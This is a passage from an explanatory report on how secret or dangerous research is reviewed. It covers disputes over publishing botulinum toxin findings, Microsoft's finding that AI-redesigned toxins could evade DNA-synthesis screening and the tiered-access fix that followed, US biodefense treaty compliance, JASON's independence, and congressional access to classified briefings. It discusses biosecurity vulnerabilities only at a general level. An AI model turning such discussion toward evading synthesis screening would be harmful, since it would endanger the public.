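The delay protected little, because Wein had already described the scenario in The New York Times on May 30 and the unpublished paper was circulating widely. This allowed two outside critics, Milton Leitenberg and George Smith, to examine it. According to the FAS Project on Government Secrecy (2005), they argued that Wein might have overstated the consequences by a factor of one billion and that scientists should rebut the paper rather than censor it.

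Wein accepted that the improvements in pasteurization might lower the toll (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2005). In *The Case of Botulinum Toxin in Milk*, Weingart, Schreiber and colleagues (2010) found in a laboratory-scale test that standard pasteurization inactivated nearly all of the toxin. They had found no earlier experimental data on the question, so the referees in 2005 probably had none to consult. The test supports the critics' view that the danger was smaller than the model implied, but it does not confirm their factor of a billion or show what would happen in a real dairy. It also could not test the government's separate claim that publication would help an attacker.

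### The "type H" toxin

In October 2013 Stephen Arnon and colleagues at the California Department of Public Health reported the first new type of botulinum toxin in more than 40 years. They had found it in a sample from a sick baby, and in their tests the existing antitoxins did not neutralize it. The Journal of Infectious Diseases normally requires authors to deposit gene sequences in a public database, but it let Arnon's team keep this one secret. The journal's deputy editor explained in CIDRAP's *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details* that the plan was to release the sequence once an antitoxin existed.

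One referee had advised against this, agreeing that releasing the sequence immediately was too risky but seeing little value in the paper without it. The referee urged the authors to wait a year or two and then publish everything. NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin* (2014) quotes this advice but leaves open whether the referees saw the sequence. If they did not, they had to trust part of the claim that the toxin was new.

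The journal also falsely assured readers, in an editorial, that a committee from several branches of government had reviewed and approved submission of the manuscripts. George Korch, a senior official at the federal health department, denied this in a letter to the journal, *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin* (Korch, 2014). He wrote that the government had not seen the manuscripts, had no authority to approve them and had not recommended withholding the sequence. Arnon had met federal officials in 2012, and Korch had told him in January 2013 that reviewers of "the available information" favored publishing the discovery. The editorial had presented this consultation as approval. California's health department, which had told reporters that federal agencies were behind the decision to withhold the sequence, later apologized for the error.

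Federal officials had asked for the bacterial strain so that they could test stockpiled treatments against it. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) first requested it in 2011 and received it in January 2014. Academic specialists had no easier time getting it. Eric Johnson, who had studied botulinum toxin for 30 years at the University of Wisconsin, wrote to the journal that nobody could evaluate the claim of a new type without the materials. The editors replied that they had expected Arnon to share the strain and data with reputable scientists, but they had not made sure that he would.

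Arnon's fear of misuse appears to have been sincere. NPR reported that his team deleted emails that might contain sensitive information and kept the sequence off computer hard drives. An Army scientist who wanted the strain still said he respected Arnon's conviction. But the secrecy also kept rival laboratories from checking his result.

Once the CDC had the strain, it found the answer fairly quickly. By December 2014 its preliminary tests showed that an existing type of antitoxin worked, and scientists at the Food and Drug Administration, who knew of those results, published the sequence. The full study followed in June 2015. According to CIDRAP, the study's first author, Susan Maslanka, guessed that the California team had used an older, weaker antitoxin. The original warning had some basis. The 2018 review *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins* noted that existing antitoxins neutralize this toxin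 much less efficiently than they do standard toxins. But the main reason for withholding the sequence had been the belief that no antitoxin worked. If Arnon had given the CDC the strain in 2011, it might have found the error before the journal had to decide anything.

Several veterans of the H5N1 dispute had at first praised the redaction. Six scientists, including Keim and Osterholm, wrote in *Redaction of Sensitive Data in the Publication of Dual Use Research* (Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues, 2013) that they knew of no earlier case in the life sciences. They also asked who would count as a responsible scientist, who could have the sequence, and whether the withholding would ever end. In 2015 Keim still thought the journal's solution effective, but he argued that the authors could have shared the sequence confidentially. He suggested giving such data to a "non-conflicted third party"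 or setting a date for their release.

### DNA screening and IBBIS

Companies that make DNA to order use software to check for dangerous requests. In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and colleagues used AI tools to redesign known toxins on a computer and found that most of the redesigns might get past this software. Horvitz took a draft to a workshop that October, where the biosecurity lead of the National Security Council told him he probably did not want to distribute it, according to MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2025).

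According to Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat*, the team spent ten months working discreetly on a patch, which it distributed to synthesis companies around the world. *Science* published the paper on October 2, 2025. The delay was put to better use than in the milk case, because the people who could repair the weakness knew about it and were working on it.

Four synthesis companies helped test the screening software and develop the fixes, according to the summary in *The Paraphrase Project*. Companies have a commercial reason to deny weaknesses in their own screening, so their cooperation is good evidence that the gap was real. It is not an outside test, however, because an executive of one of the synthesis companies co-wrote the paper. The simulation also could not show that a redesigned toxin would still be poisonous, which would take laboratory work.

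The researchers' advisers disagreed about how much to publish. Some wanted full transparency so that other scientists could reproduce the work, and some wanted restraint. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the researchers settled on a tiered access system for data and methods, which they run with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit. The conditions for access become stricter as the material becomes more dangerous. Anyone can read the findings in the journal, but researchers need permission to get the restricted material. The H5N1 plan had failed partly because nobody was ready to manage this kind of access.

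Vetting applicants is the difficult part of any such system. A gatekeeper can confirm a name and an employer fairly easily, but judging what an applicant will do with the data, or whether to trust a capable critic without institutional backing, is harder. Peer review does not remove the need for outside access. A referee's approval is worth more if he examined the restricted data as well as the text, but other specialists may still want to repeat the tests.

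IBBIS comes close to the third party that Keim wanted, but it has a conflict of interest. Its technical lead, Tessa Alexanian, co-authored the paper, as Microsoft said when introducing her on a podcast about the project. She presumably knows which details are sensitive, which is useful in a gatekeeper. But a skeptic who wants to test the paper with the restricted data must apply to an organization whose employee helped write it. A right of appeal to someone outside the author group would reduce that conflict.

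Some biosecurity specialists want to control access to AI tools for biology as well as to the data behind a paper. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes such a system for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit. According to the summary in *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), access would depend on how risky each tool is. Someone would have to vet users for as long as a tool stayed in use, while a journal's involvement with a paper largely ends at publication.

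## Who checks that classified biodefense research is legal?

Journal editors and referees never see research that stays classified. That includes some of the most sensitive biodefense work, in which governments study germ weapons to protect people against them. In the United States, the department that pays for a secret project usually decides whether it breaks the treaty that bans biological weapons.

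### A treaty that depends on purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapons. Article I bars countries from making or keeping germs or toxins if the type or amount has "no justification for prophylactic, protective, or other peaceful purposes". It also bars them from making or acquiring munitions or delivery devices "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes" or in war. The article's text appears in *Ensuring Compliance With the Biological Weapons Convention* (2009), a report by the University of Maryland research center CISSM on a February 2008 meeting of officials and outside experts.

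The article doesn't list forbidden germs. A laboratory may grow anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine, but growing the same bacteria for a weapon is illegal, and an inspector who saw only the culture could not tell its purpose. A very large stock is some evidence of a weapon, since it is hard to explain as vaccine research. But some people at the 2008 meeting expected the types and quantities a laboratory holds to become less useful as signs of a violation.

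Outsiders therefore have to judge a government's intentions, and the government's own word is poor evidence. The Soviet Union and Iraq both ran germ-weapons programs and insisted that the programs were defensive, which is also what honest governments say about their biodefense research.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no provisions for verification, unlike major chemical and nuclear weapons agreements (IDSA, 2023). In 1994 its member states formed a group to negotiate a binding protocol that would make relevant laboratories and activities more transparent, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. The draft would have required countries to disclose where they did certain kinds of defensive research and to accept international inspections of those sites. The United States rejected it in 2001, the talks failed, and the members did not return to verification for two decades. The WMD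 Commission, an international panel quoted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, found that the treaty had no standing institution to oversee compliance or investigate suspicious outbreaks.

### The three projects disclosed in 2001

A few weeks after the US rejection, the New York Times article *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001) disclosed secret American research that some officials thought came close to the treaty's limits. The article described three projects but did not name the second, which is usually called Bacchus.

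| | Clear Vision | Bacchus | Jefferson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran it | Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) | Pentagon experts | Defense Intelligence Agency |
| What it involved | A partial model of a Soviet-designed germ bomb | A small germ plant built from commercial equipment | A planned copy of a modified anthrax strain that Russian scientists had reported |
| Stated purpose | To learn how much damage the Soviet weapon could do | To show how easily terrorists or a hostile state could build a plant | To find out whether the vaccine given to US soldiers would still work |
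| Who reviewed its legality | CIA lawyers, then several departments led by a White House lawyer | The newspaper reported no legal review | Pentagon lawyers, with White House approval still to come |

The CIA and the Pentagon tested the model bomb and the plant with harmless substitutes for germs, and the bomb lacked a fuse and other essential parts. These facts support the claim that neither was a usable weapon, but they do not settle whether building them was legal.

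The CIA's lawyers approved Clear Vision because its intent was defensive. The White House learned of the project only after it was under way, and the joint assessment that followed also found no violation. After the tests ended in 2000, officials argued again about the project's legality and did not agree. A State Department official held that the ban on developing weapons covered even a partial model, whatever the reason for building it. The wording of Article I allows both views. A model built to study a threat is permitted if "designed" refers to the maker's intention, but a copy of a bomb that Soviet engineers designed for war looks much more doubtful if the word refers to the object.

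The reviews also had gaps. Former officials told Miller and colleagues that the Pentagon had not reported the germ plant to the White House and that nobody had ever briefed President Clinton on the programs. A CIA spokesman replied that the agency had briefed National Security Council staff and the congressional oversight committees. Both statements could be true, because the spokesman was speaking only for the CIA, and its lawyers had no reason to ask what the Pentagon was building in Nevada. Nobody was responsible for reviewing the three efforts together, though officials conceded that Washington would have protested loudly if a country it distrusted had carried out all three.

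Other governments appear to have known little or nothing about this. The Times reported that the projects had not been disclosed before, though it is unclear whether the annual US declarations to treaty members had alluded to any of the work. Administration officials said the need to keep such projects secret was a significant reason for rejecting the protocol. Under the protocol, inspectors could probably have visited sites including an Ohio laboratory of Battelle, the contractor that tested the model bomb and was due to make the anthrax strain.

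After the story became public, the White House acknowledged the research and called it purely defensive, RFE/RL (2001) reported. A Pentagon spokeswoman said the United States had complied with the treaty in all instances, according to the transcript in International Information Programs' *U.S Meeting Biological treaty Obligations, Defense Says* (2001). Neither statement gave other countries a way to check the lawyers' conclusion.

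### How Homeland Security reviews its own projects

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which Congress created the following year, has a much more formal procedure. Its laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, the National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center (NBACC), needs one. NBACC has more than 150 employees who study emerging biological threats and support intelligence assessments, according to DHS's *National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center*. The nonprofit Battelle National Biodefense Institute manages the laboratory under contract, according to OrangeSlices AI's *DHS announces intent to re-award $480M National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center*.

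A 2005 directive requires DHS to assess research for treaty compliance at the start, before it approves funding, after any significant change, and whenever a concern arises. The directive covers contractors as well as staff. CISSM reports that in February 2008 a compliance office was reviewing about 150 projects a year, including paper studies.

Researchers filled in a checklist and wrote a summary of the project. The office's analysts then placed the project in one of three categories. Category 1 projects raised no compliance concern. Category 2 covered projects that might look like violations to others, for example because they would produce data on critical vulnerabilities. Category 3 included every project that met one of NSABB's seven definitions of an "experiment of concern" and most projects that used a pathogen or toxin on the government's list of dangerous agents.

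A Compliance Review Group, which met two or three times a year, made the final decision. The deputy secretary of homeland security or a designee chaired it. The other core members were the department's general counsel, its assistant secretary for policy and its under secretary for science and technology, and the chief medical officer or the intelligence chief could join them. The group received written summaries of Category 1 projects and a briefing on each Category 2 project. For Category 3 projects, it also heard from the scientist or manager in charge, and every member had to sign the decision. Projects normally needed the group's approval before work began, but an urgent Category 1 project could start before the group approved it.

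This is a serious procedure that applies to every project, includes a check on how the project will look to others, and would probably have caught something like the Nevada plant before anyone built it. But everyone who voted worked for the department. The under secretary for science and technology also had conflicting roles. His directorate funded NBACC's programs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center*, and he was responsible for bringing doubtful projects to the group. The department consulted the State Department and other agencies informally, so their officials could object but had no vote.

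If the group could not agree, the secretary of homeland security would decide, but no case had reached the secretary by February 2008. Like the microbiology journals' record of never rejecting a paper over dual-use concerns, this means little without knowing how many projects the group refused or changed. The office kept written findings in an internal archive, and CISSM's account doesn't mention any public version of the decisions.

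O'Donnell (2019), in *DHS CAPO-Federal Select Agent Program Joint Inspection Overview*, describes the same office, where he managed regulatory compliance. By then it was called the Compliance Assurance Program Office and was still part of the science and technology directorate. Treaty compliance was one of its eight areas of work. The office had to clear any project that used a listed pathogen or toxin before work began, even if the amount was too small for the federal regulations to apply, and it followed up with document reviews and site visits. O'Donnell doesn't mention the senior review group, and it is unclear whether that group still decides cases as it did in 2008 or what has changed since 2019.

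The office had also joined 47 inspections with the Federal Select Agent Program, which the health and agriculture departments run to regulate dangerous pathogens. The program's inspectors had the advantage of coming from outside DHS, but its regulations cover the safe and secure handling of pathogens, and a laboratory could follow all of them while making a weapon. The compliance office did not write its own report on these inspections.

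### The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies

DHS was the exception in 2008. The Pentagon spent $913 million on biodefense in 2007, compared with $136 million at DHS, but its projects went ahead unless someone stopped them. Each part of the Pentagon certified its own compliance, without common criteria. A treaty manager collected the reports once a year, and a review group met only on request. The Pentagon has since replaced the underlying directive with *Implementation of, and Compliance with, Arms Control Agreements* (2020), and it still has a treaty manager.

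The intelligence agencies, which had produced the most disputed of the three projects, were still designing a review system more than six years after the disclosure. They expected it to be ad hoc because they had few programs to review. Theirs was the weakest known system, and outsiders were least able to see the life-science research it covered because most of that research was classified or soon would be.

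### What secrecy protects and what it costs

US officials opposed the inspection protocol because they thought it would guide adversaries to the country's most serious vulnerabilities. In Jefferson, for example, if the modified anthrax strain had defeated the soldiers' vaccine, publishing that result would clearly have created an information hazard. Britain has the same difficulty. Its officials told the 2008 meeting that compliance questions are most acute in hazard assessment, which often starts from intelligence and is therefore hard to discuss in public.

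This is a good reason to withhold results, but a weaker one for hiding that a project exists. Announcing that the Pentagon was testing its anthrax vaccine against new strains would not have revealed to an enemy how to defeat the vaccine. Clear Vision is a harder case, because the CIA had reports that at least one country was trying to buy the Soviet bomblets, and announcing the project might have exposed what the agency knew.

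James Leonard, who led the US delegation that negotiated the treaty, argued that such experiments should be done in the open. He called the research, as the reporters described it to him, "foolish, but not illegal". In his experience, when a secret program came to light, other countries ignored the fine legal distinctions and interpreted it in the harshest way. A rival could then start or expand its own secret program, also for defense.

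The reaction in 2001 only partly supports him. The Times of London expected the disclosure to deepen rifts with allies, and a headline listed by the Acronym Institute (2001) reported that the anthrax plan worried Russians. But Brugger (2001), in *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted*, found little international response. The attacks of September 11 came a week after the story and may have drawn attention away from it. A government that quietly expanded its own program in response would also have had no reason to say so.

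At the 2008 meeting, some participants said that agencies have an inherent conflict of interest when they review their own projects, and that informal contacts between departments had not always led to enough scrutiny. Others answered that a formal review by several agencies would cause unacceptable delays, and that colleagues would notice a violation and speak up. In Clear Vision's case, colleagues did speak up, but the CIA had already started building. A compromise proposal would require outside review only for projects close to the legal limit. This would address most of the complaint about delay, but someone inside the agency would still have to decide which projects were that close.

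### Outside reviewers, declarations and visits

After a 1988 inquiry into Canada's chemical and biological defense work, its defense department set up a review committee of three experts from outside government, all with Secret clearances. The committee heard about every project, including classified ones. It inspected laboratories and records, and could speak to researchers privately and away from the site. Scientific societies nominated candidates and the chair chose among them, but defense leaders picked the chair from the existing members.

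The committee had better access and more independence than anyone in the DHS procedure. Its freedom to report was more limited, because its public annual report covered only the unclassified part of the program. It judged whether the work was defensive and safe, and left the formal treaty review to the foreign ministry and other departments. A US version would need lawyers as well as scientists, because the officials in the Clear Vision dispute knew what the CIA had built but disagreed about what the treaty allowed. Its members might also need clearances above Secret, because the H5N1 board was briefed at the Secret level and could not examine the intelligence behind the assessment it received.

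Such a committee could reassure Canadians more easily than it could reassure Russians, because a foreign government has little reason to trust experts whom the other side selected and cleared. Declarations and visits are meant to reassure foreign governments.

Treaty members already submit annual declarations about their biodefense programs, called confidence-building measures. The WMD Commission observed that nobody publicly reviews the data, so the declarations get little political attention and countries have little incentive to file them. Fuller declarations could list each project's general purpose and the body that reviewed its legality, while leaving out results. A country could still omit a secret project, but its government would risk a leak like the one in 2001, which would expose the false or incomplete declaration as well as the program. NTI's *Enhancing Transparency for Bioscience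 Research and Development* (2025) adds that openness can help counter deliberate misinformation about legitimate laboratories.

In a peer-review visit, one country invites experts from others to tour its facilities and question its staff. Unlike the host's own officials, the visitors are independent of the host, and they can compare what they see with what it declared. But the host chooses the buildings, so a visit is unlikely to reveal a hidden program. Secrecy rules would also restrict the visit. A 2018 Air Force instruction, summarized by FAS, requires even the most tightly secured programs to obey arms-control treaties, but also directs officials to protect those programs from unnecessary exposure during verification. Visitors who were refused entry to a room could infer little from the refusal, because governments that comply with the treaties also restrict access.

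Germany avoided much of the problem. Its armed forces did no classified biodefense research, published the topics and goals of their medical projects, and included foreign nationals on the council that reviewed proposals. They had only 15 to 20 biodefense projects in a year and were unlikely to fund one whose findings had considerable potential for abuse. The United States could not copy this without giving up some of the threat studies it considers necessary. But it could adopt the Canadian model for its classified projects and declare more about the rest, and neither step requires other countries to agree.

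An international system does need their agreement. A working group set up in 2022 is negotiating on transparency and verification, among other topics. It was still revising the draft of its final report when its August 2026 session ended, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reported that five negotiating days were left before the group must send its recommendations to the treaty's 2027 review conference. In its *Statement by the United States* (October 2025), the U.S. government promised to lead efforts to strengthen the treaty with modern tools. Any resulting inspection system would face the same objection that Washington raised in 2001.

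## Can scientists with clearances stay independent of the agencies they advise?

Canada's biodefense committee examined the secret work of one department. JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists, has studied secret technical problems for many US agencies since 1960. The group chooses its own new members, so an agency cannot easily fill it with allies. But agencies decide which questions to pay for and usually who may read the answers, and the Pentagon has twice ended the group's contract.

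### How the group works

After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, about 20 physicists founded JASON to advise the government on nuclear matters. As the science writer Ann Finkbeiner explained in *JASON past, present, and future* (2011), the group's own managers invite new members, who stay as long as they like unless the managers ask them to leave. The group began adding other kinds of scientists in the 1970s, and by 2011 only half the members were physicists.

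All JASON members hold top-secret clearances. JASON cannot grant these itself, so the government could presumably keep someone out by refusing to clear them. The organization that manages JASON's contract handles the clearance paperwork. According to Govly's *JASON Advisory Group Program Management, Logistics, and Security Support Services* (2026), a summary of a Pentagon notice, this paperwork includes clearances for information about intelligence sources and for the most tightly restricted programs. The manager must also run a secure facility where members can read the classified material.

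JASON's members spend six weeks each summer in La Jolla, California, answering questions from five to ten agencies. The questions must be specific, and the answers must rest on equations and scientific first principles. JASON does not advise on policy. When the biochemist Gerald Joyce was about to become its head in autumn 2011, he planned to list the members' areas of expertise and ask regular sponsors which ones they needed most. That would give sponsors some influence on the work even before they submitted a question. But JASON had more requests than it could accept, which made it easier to turn one down.

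In 2004 JASON members earned $850 a day. According to Finkbeiner, they could have made ten times as much consulting for industry. Most also have university jobs, so an individual member loses little if a sponsor dislikes a report. The group is more vulnerable because all its money comes through one contract, which the nonprofit MITRE Corporation manages. According to an official quoted in *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel* (Aftergood, 2019), the main contract doesn't pay for studies but allows any agency to order one, and without it other agencies have no ready way to hire the group.

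Finkbeiner estimated that half to three-quarters of JASON's studies were classified. The Federation of American Scientists reported in 2020 that most JASON products were classified or otherwise restricted. Some unclassified reports are also hard to get. The Department of Agriculture refused to release one on crop production, claiming it was part of the department's internal deliberations. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) refused to release another, "Counterspace", on the same ground and because it contained export-controlled information, according to the federation.

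### Nuclear weapons in Vietnam

JASON's 1967 study of nuclear weapons in Vietnam is unusual because members chose the question themselves. War games had indicated that nuclear weapons might help the United States, and a member heard a senior officer suggest using one occasionally to keep the enemy guessing. According to *JASON and the Bureaucrats*, an article from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, this alarmed some members enough to write a secret report.

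Dyson, Gomer and colleagues (1967), in *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia*, asked what would happen if the United States used nuclear weapons on the battlefield, and what would happen if the enemy did the same. They relied heavily on existing military studies. In two of the war games, each nuclear strike caused about 100 enemy casualties on average. But the games sent large forces into intense battles within days, which gave the nuclear weapons excellent targets, while in Vietnam the enemy moved in small groups under forest cover. In one military exercise, a two-seat reconnaissance plane flew eight sorties over targets including a tank company and a missile site and found none of them.

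The authors also considered blocking supply trails by knocking down trees with nuclear blasts. Because a tree can be knocked down only once, the value of this depended on how fast the enemy could cut new trails. The authors assumed that one man could clear ten feet a day. At that rate 50,000 men would clear about 95 miles a day, and the authors concluded that they could reopen a substantial fraction of the trails in a month or two. At one foot a day, the job would take 10 to 20 months, and the authors thought that blocking the trails could then be decisive if the war ended within a year. They acknowledged that the ten-foot figure was a guess and that the question needed further study.

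Their other main argument concerned American bases. US forces were concentrated in 14 of them, with about 70 target areas in all. They estimated that about 100 ten-kiloton weapons in a coordinated strike would essentially destroy the US ability to fight in Vietnam. They concluded that nuclear weapons would give the United States no decisive advantage if it alone used them, and that the military effects would be strongly adverse if the enemy could reply. Four men had spent three man-months in total on the study, and they called almost all their conclusions tentative.

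They wrote that they wanted to avoid political and moral judgments as far as possible. One of them, the physicist Steven Weinberg, later admitted that the conclusions were pretty much what they had expected. He said that he would not have helped write the report otherwise, for ethical reasons that the report left out. They were independent of the Pentagon, but they weren't neutral. That is a reason to check a guess like the ten feet a day more carefully, though it doesn't make their arithmetic wrong.

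Seymour Deitchman, who worked for 28 years at the institute that published the study, said that, as far as he knew, talk of using nuclear weapons in Vietnam stopped after the study. The talk may have stopped for other reasons.

The Pentagon took 19 years to answer a Freedom of Information Act request from the Nautilus Institute, a research group, for the study, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Bad Idea in Vietnam, an Even Worse Idea Today*. The public could first read it in March 2003, 36 years after its completion. Readers could then check the reasoning and the use of the war games, but not the forecast, because the United States never used nuclear weapons in Vietnam.

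### How long plutonium lasts

The core of a nuclear warhead contains a plutonium shell called a pit. Radioactive decay damages the plutonium's crystal structure and leaves tiny amounts of helium inside it. If this eventually made warheads unreliable, the United States would have to make new pits. Officials had earlier estimated that pits would last at least 45 to 60 years.

In 2006 JASON reviewed new estimates of pit lifetimes by the two laboratories that design warheads, Los Alamos and Livermore. The laboratories had examined old pits and results from past nuclear tests, and had added a faster-decaying form of plutonium to metal samples to speed up their aging. JASON published an unclassified summary, *Pit Lifetime*, in January 2007. JASON judged the laboratories' method scientifically valid and found that, considering only plutonium aging, most types of pit would last at least 100 years.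 The laboratories had proposed or begun remedies for the others.

The public got the main conclusion within months. Scientists elsewhere could study how plutonium metal ages, but they could not check how much change each warhead design could tolerate, because that information is classified. In 2012 Livermore reported that samples aged to the equivalent of about 150 years showed no unexpected problems. That supports the 2006 finding, although Livermore was one of the laboratories under review.

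The finding that pits last a long time weakened the case for new warheads, so some people in the weapons program did not welcome it. Finkbeiner credits one of JASON's stockpile studies with helping to defeat the George W. Bush administration's plan for a new bomb, the Reliable Replacement Warhead.

### The sounds in Havana

In late 2016 US diplomats in Cuba began reporting strange noises, followed by pain, vertigo and difficulty concentrating. The condition became known as Havana syndrome, and many people suspected a microwave or sonic weapon. The State Department asked JASON to investigate, and the group finished its secret report, *Acoustic Signals and Physiological Effects on U.S. Diplomats in Cuba*, in November 2018.

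JASON had eight recordings and extensively analyzed two cellphone videos from one patient. BuzzFeed News, which obtained the report through a Freedom of Information Act request in 2021, reported that the scientists compared the videos with recordings of insects and concluded with "high confidence" that the sound in that case came from a loud species of cricket. Their "low confidence" alternative was a concrete-vibrating machine with worn bearings. The Wi-Fi and other electronics in the house had worked normally during the incident, which counted against microwaves as the cause. According to the extracts in Harper's Magazine (2022), the sound was too weak to injure anyone.

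The report was much less definite about the injuries. The scientists thought mass psychology might explain important parts of them, but they had no medical data from before the incidents. They also could not rule out that an adversary had played harmless sounds to hide another way of making people ill. In 2011 JASON's members did not think they could usefully do social-science studies, so the group's view on mass psychology deserves less weight than its analysis of the recordings.

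James Lin, a biomedical engineer who favored the microwave explanation, objected that pulsed microwaves produce a sound inside the head that an ordinary recorder cannot pick up, so he thought the recordings could not have come from real cases. If he is right, JASON correctly identified a cricket but learned little about the injuries. The JASON scientists had considered this effect and judged it highly unlikely that microwaves had mimicked sounds both in people's heads and in their electronics. That answers the claim that the phones recorded the weapon, but it does not fully answer Lin, who argued that they could not have recorded it.

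Outsiders could check the cricket finding before they knew about the report. The Associated Press had obtained a recording and shared it with Stubbs and Montealegre-Z, biologists at Berkeley and the University of Lincoln, who also traced the sound to crickets (2019). Neither group needed the other's permission to study the sound, though two groups using similar methods could make the same mistake.

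Secrecy did more harm by keeping one group of reviewers from seeing another's work. In 2020 a National Academies panel, also working for the State Department, called microwaves the "most plausible" cause. David Relman, who had earlier served on the H5N1 board, chaired the panel. It never received JASON's report, and the State Department declined to tell BuzzFeed News why. The panel might have kept its conclusion after reading the report, but it would have had to address the evidence against it. A senior official in the Biden administration said JASON's report had not informed the government's response. In a later report, JASON again found no compelling evidence of an attack with microwaves or other directed energy.

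Much of the released text is redacted, and the cause of the injuries remains in dispute.

### Two canceled contracts

In 2002 DARPA, which managed JASON's contract and provided nearly half of its budget, told the group to accept three people as members. JASON answered that it chose its own members and that the three did not meet its criteria. DARPA then ended the contract.

JASON survived because a higher Pentagon office decided it was worth keeping. The Nautilus Institute dates the break with the previous sponsor to March and the new contract to June. JASON had risked closing rather than let a sponsor pick its members, but it still needed a different sponsor to continue.

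The second dispute was over the contract. In late March 2019, days before the old contract expired, the Pentagon's research and engineering office canceled the competition for a new one and offered to buy a single study instead. According to Aftergood, this would have removed the arrangement that let other agencies commission work. So the decision may have hurt those agencies more than it hurt the Pentagon.

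The Pentagon said that ending JASON's contract made economic sense, though the group cost only about $7 million a year out of a $700 billion budget. Steven Aftergood, who followed government secrecy for the Federation of American Scientists, thought the Pentagon was tired of hearing that its ideas would not work. JASON's members had offered "the opposite of cheerleading", he said in WAMC's *After Pentagon Ends Contract, Top-Secret Scientists Group Vows To Carry On*. His explanation is plausible, but the officials who made the decision did not elaborate, and even an insider who described the contract to Aftergood did not know the reason.

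The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency, took over in April and funded JASON through January 2020. It had three JASON studies under way or planned, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Cans JASON Even As Group Works Three Studies For NNSA*. On May 3, members of Congress from both parties protested the Pentagon's decision to drop JASON and asked for a permanent home for the group.

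The rescue created its own conflict of interest. One of the three studies was a new look at plutonium aging, a question that mattered to NNSA because it wanted to resume making pits on a large scale. NNSA was now also the agency keeping JASON open. In a letter that November, JASON urged the government to restart pit production as quickly as possible, which suited NNSA. It also wrote that research on plutonium aging had received too little priority over the previous decade. That unwelcome criticism suggests that JASON had not simply given its new sponsor what it wanted. But a reader of only the 2007 summary would have been surprised by the urgency about pit production, and could not have seen the classified evidence that might explain it.

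In December 2019 Congress directed the Pentagon to make a new arrangement with JASON. The Federation of American Scientists (2019) reported that lawmakers expected a different Pentagon office to manage it. The Pentagon requested no money for the group in its next budget, so the House added $3 million for overhead. MITRE won a new contract in 2021 as the only bidder, according to the contract-data site HigherGov.

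That contract was due to expire on August 27, 2026. In March the Pentagon raised the contract's spending limit, according to GovContractFinder's *Justification and Approval for Department of War's JASON Program* (2026). It also placed an order worth up to $7.0 million for support through February 2027, according to HigherGov (2026). In May it began looking for an organization to manage the group after August. HigherGov's *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete* puts the membership at about 70 and reports that the Pentagon planned to consider only university-affiliated and federally funded research centers, because it wanted unbiased research. These steps suggest that the Pentagon meant to continue the program, but the group, founded in 1960, still depended on short extensions and a new search for a manager.

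### What self-selection can and cannot protect

The case for letting JASON choose its own members is strong, because officials then can't get a favorable answer by appointing people who will give it. The Defense Department picks most of its other scientific advisers, often from the defense industry. In 2020 the Federation of American Scientists contrasted JASON with the Defense Business Board, to which the Trump administration had appointed political allies.

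The same rule makes the group hard to check from outside. JASON rejected DARPA's three candidates under its own criteria, and outsiders cannot tell whether they were unqualified or just unwelcome. When Joyce was about to become head in 2011, he had been a member for 14 years, less than the median member. Only 10 percent of members were women. People who choose their own colleagues tend to choose people they already know and respect, so the group can share a blind spot for decades. According to POGO, only the chair and vice-chair publicly acknowledged their membership in 2019, so an outsider could not look up the other members' consulting work or investments.

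Long service has advantages. Members remember earlier versions of a proposal, and classified science often has few other critics because it cannot go through ordinary peer review. JASON has also brought in new expertise, for example by adding biologists in the 1990s. Publishing members' names and outside interests would make the group easier to check while still letting JASON choose its members. Publication could also expose members to pressure or to attention from foreign spies.

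JASON's selection of its own members does not affect which officials ask it questions. Sponsors told Finkbeiner that they don't ask JASON unless they really want the answer. Officials have good reason to call the group when they suspect that a technology is failing but their own advisers are too polite to say so, and good reason to avoid it when they are protecting a bad project.

JASON's best-known successes are limited evidence of independence, because in each case someone in government was willing to hear bad news. JASON found that making an army rail gun small enough for a tank would require too many unlikely advances, and the Pentagon's research and engineering office canceled the program on its advice. It also found fatal flaws in a proposed "hafnium bomb". According to POGO, Peter Zimmerman, a former State Department arms-control official, paid only $20,000 for that review, and Congress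 then ended a program that would have cost tens of millions. JASON does not formally track what happens after its studies, so nobody can say how often a sponsor ignored or suppressed one.

Congress can partly correct for this. It has sometimes withheld further money for a program at the nuclear laboratories until JASON reviewed it. The laboratories then cannot avoid the review, although JASON still depends on them for most of the data.

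## What can legislators do with risk information they are told in secret?

Congress can force an agency to accept an outside review because it controls the agency's money. But members of Congress usually learn about secret risks from the agencies, in briefings where officials decide what to show. A member worried by a briefing may not be free to tell a colleague, an expert or a voter why.

### Who hears what

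Members of Congress do not need security clearances, but the executive branch still decides what most classified files contain and who may see them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026), representatives swear once per Congress not to disclose classified information without authorization, while senators take no such oath.

Staff do need clearances, and few have them. Each representative may have two cleared aides. Senators may also have two, or three if they sit on certain committees, such as Armed Services, and can ask their party leaders for an exception. A representative's personal aides cannot get access to "sensitive compartmented information", which includes much of what agencies learn from secret sources. A representative who is not on a relevant committee may therefore have to read the most technical intelligence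 without help from her own aides.

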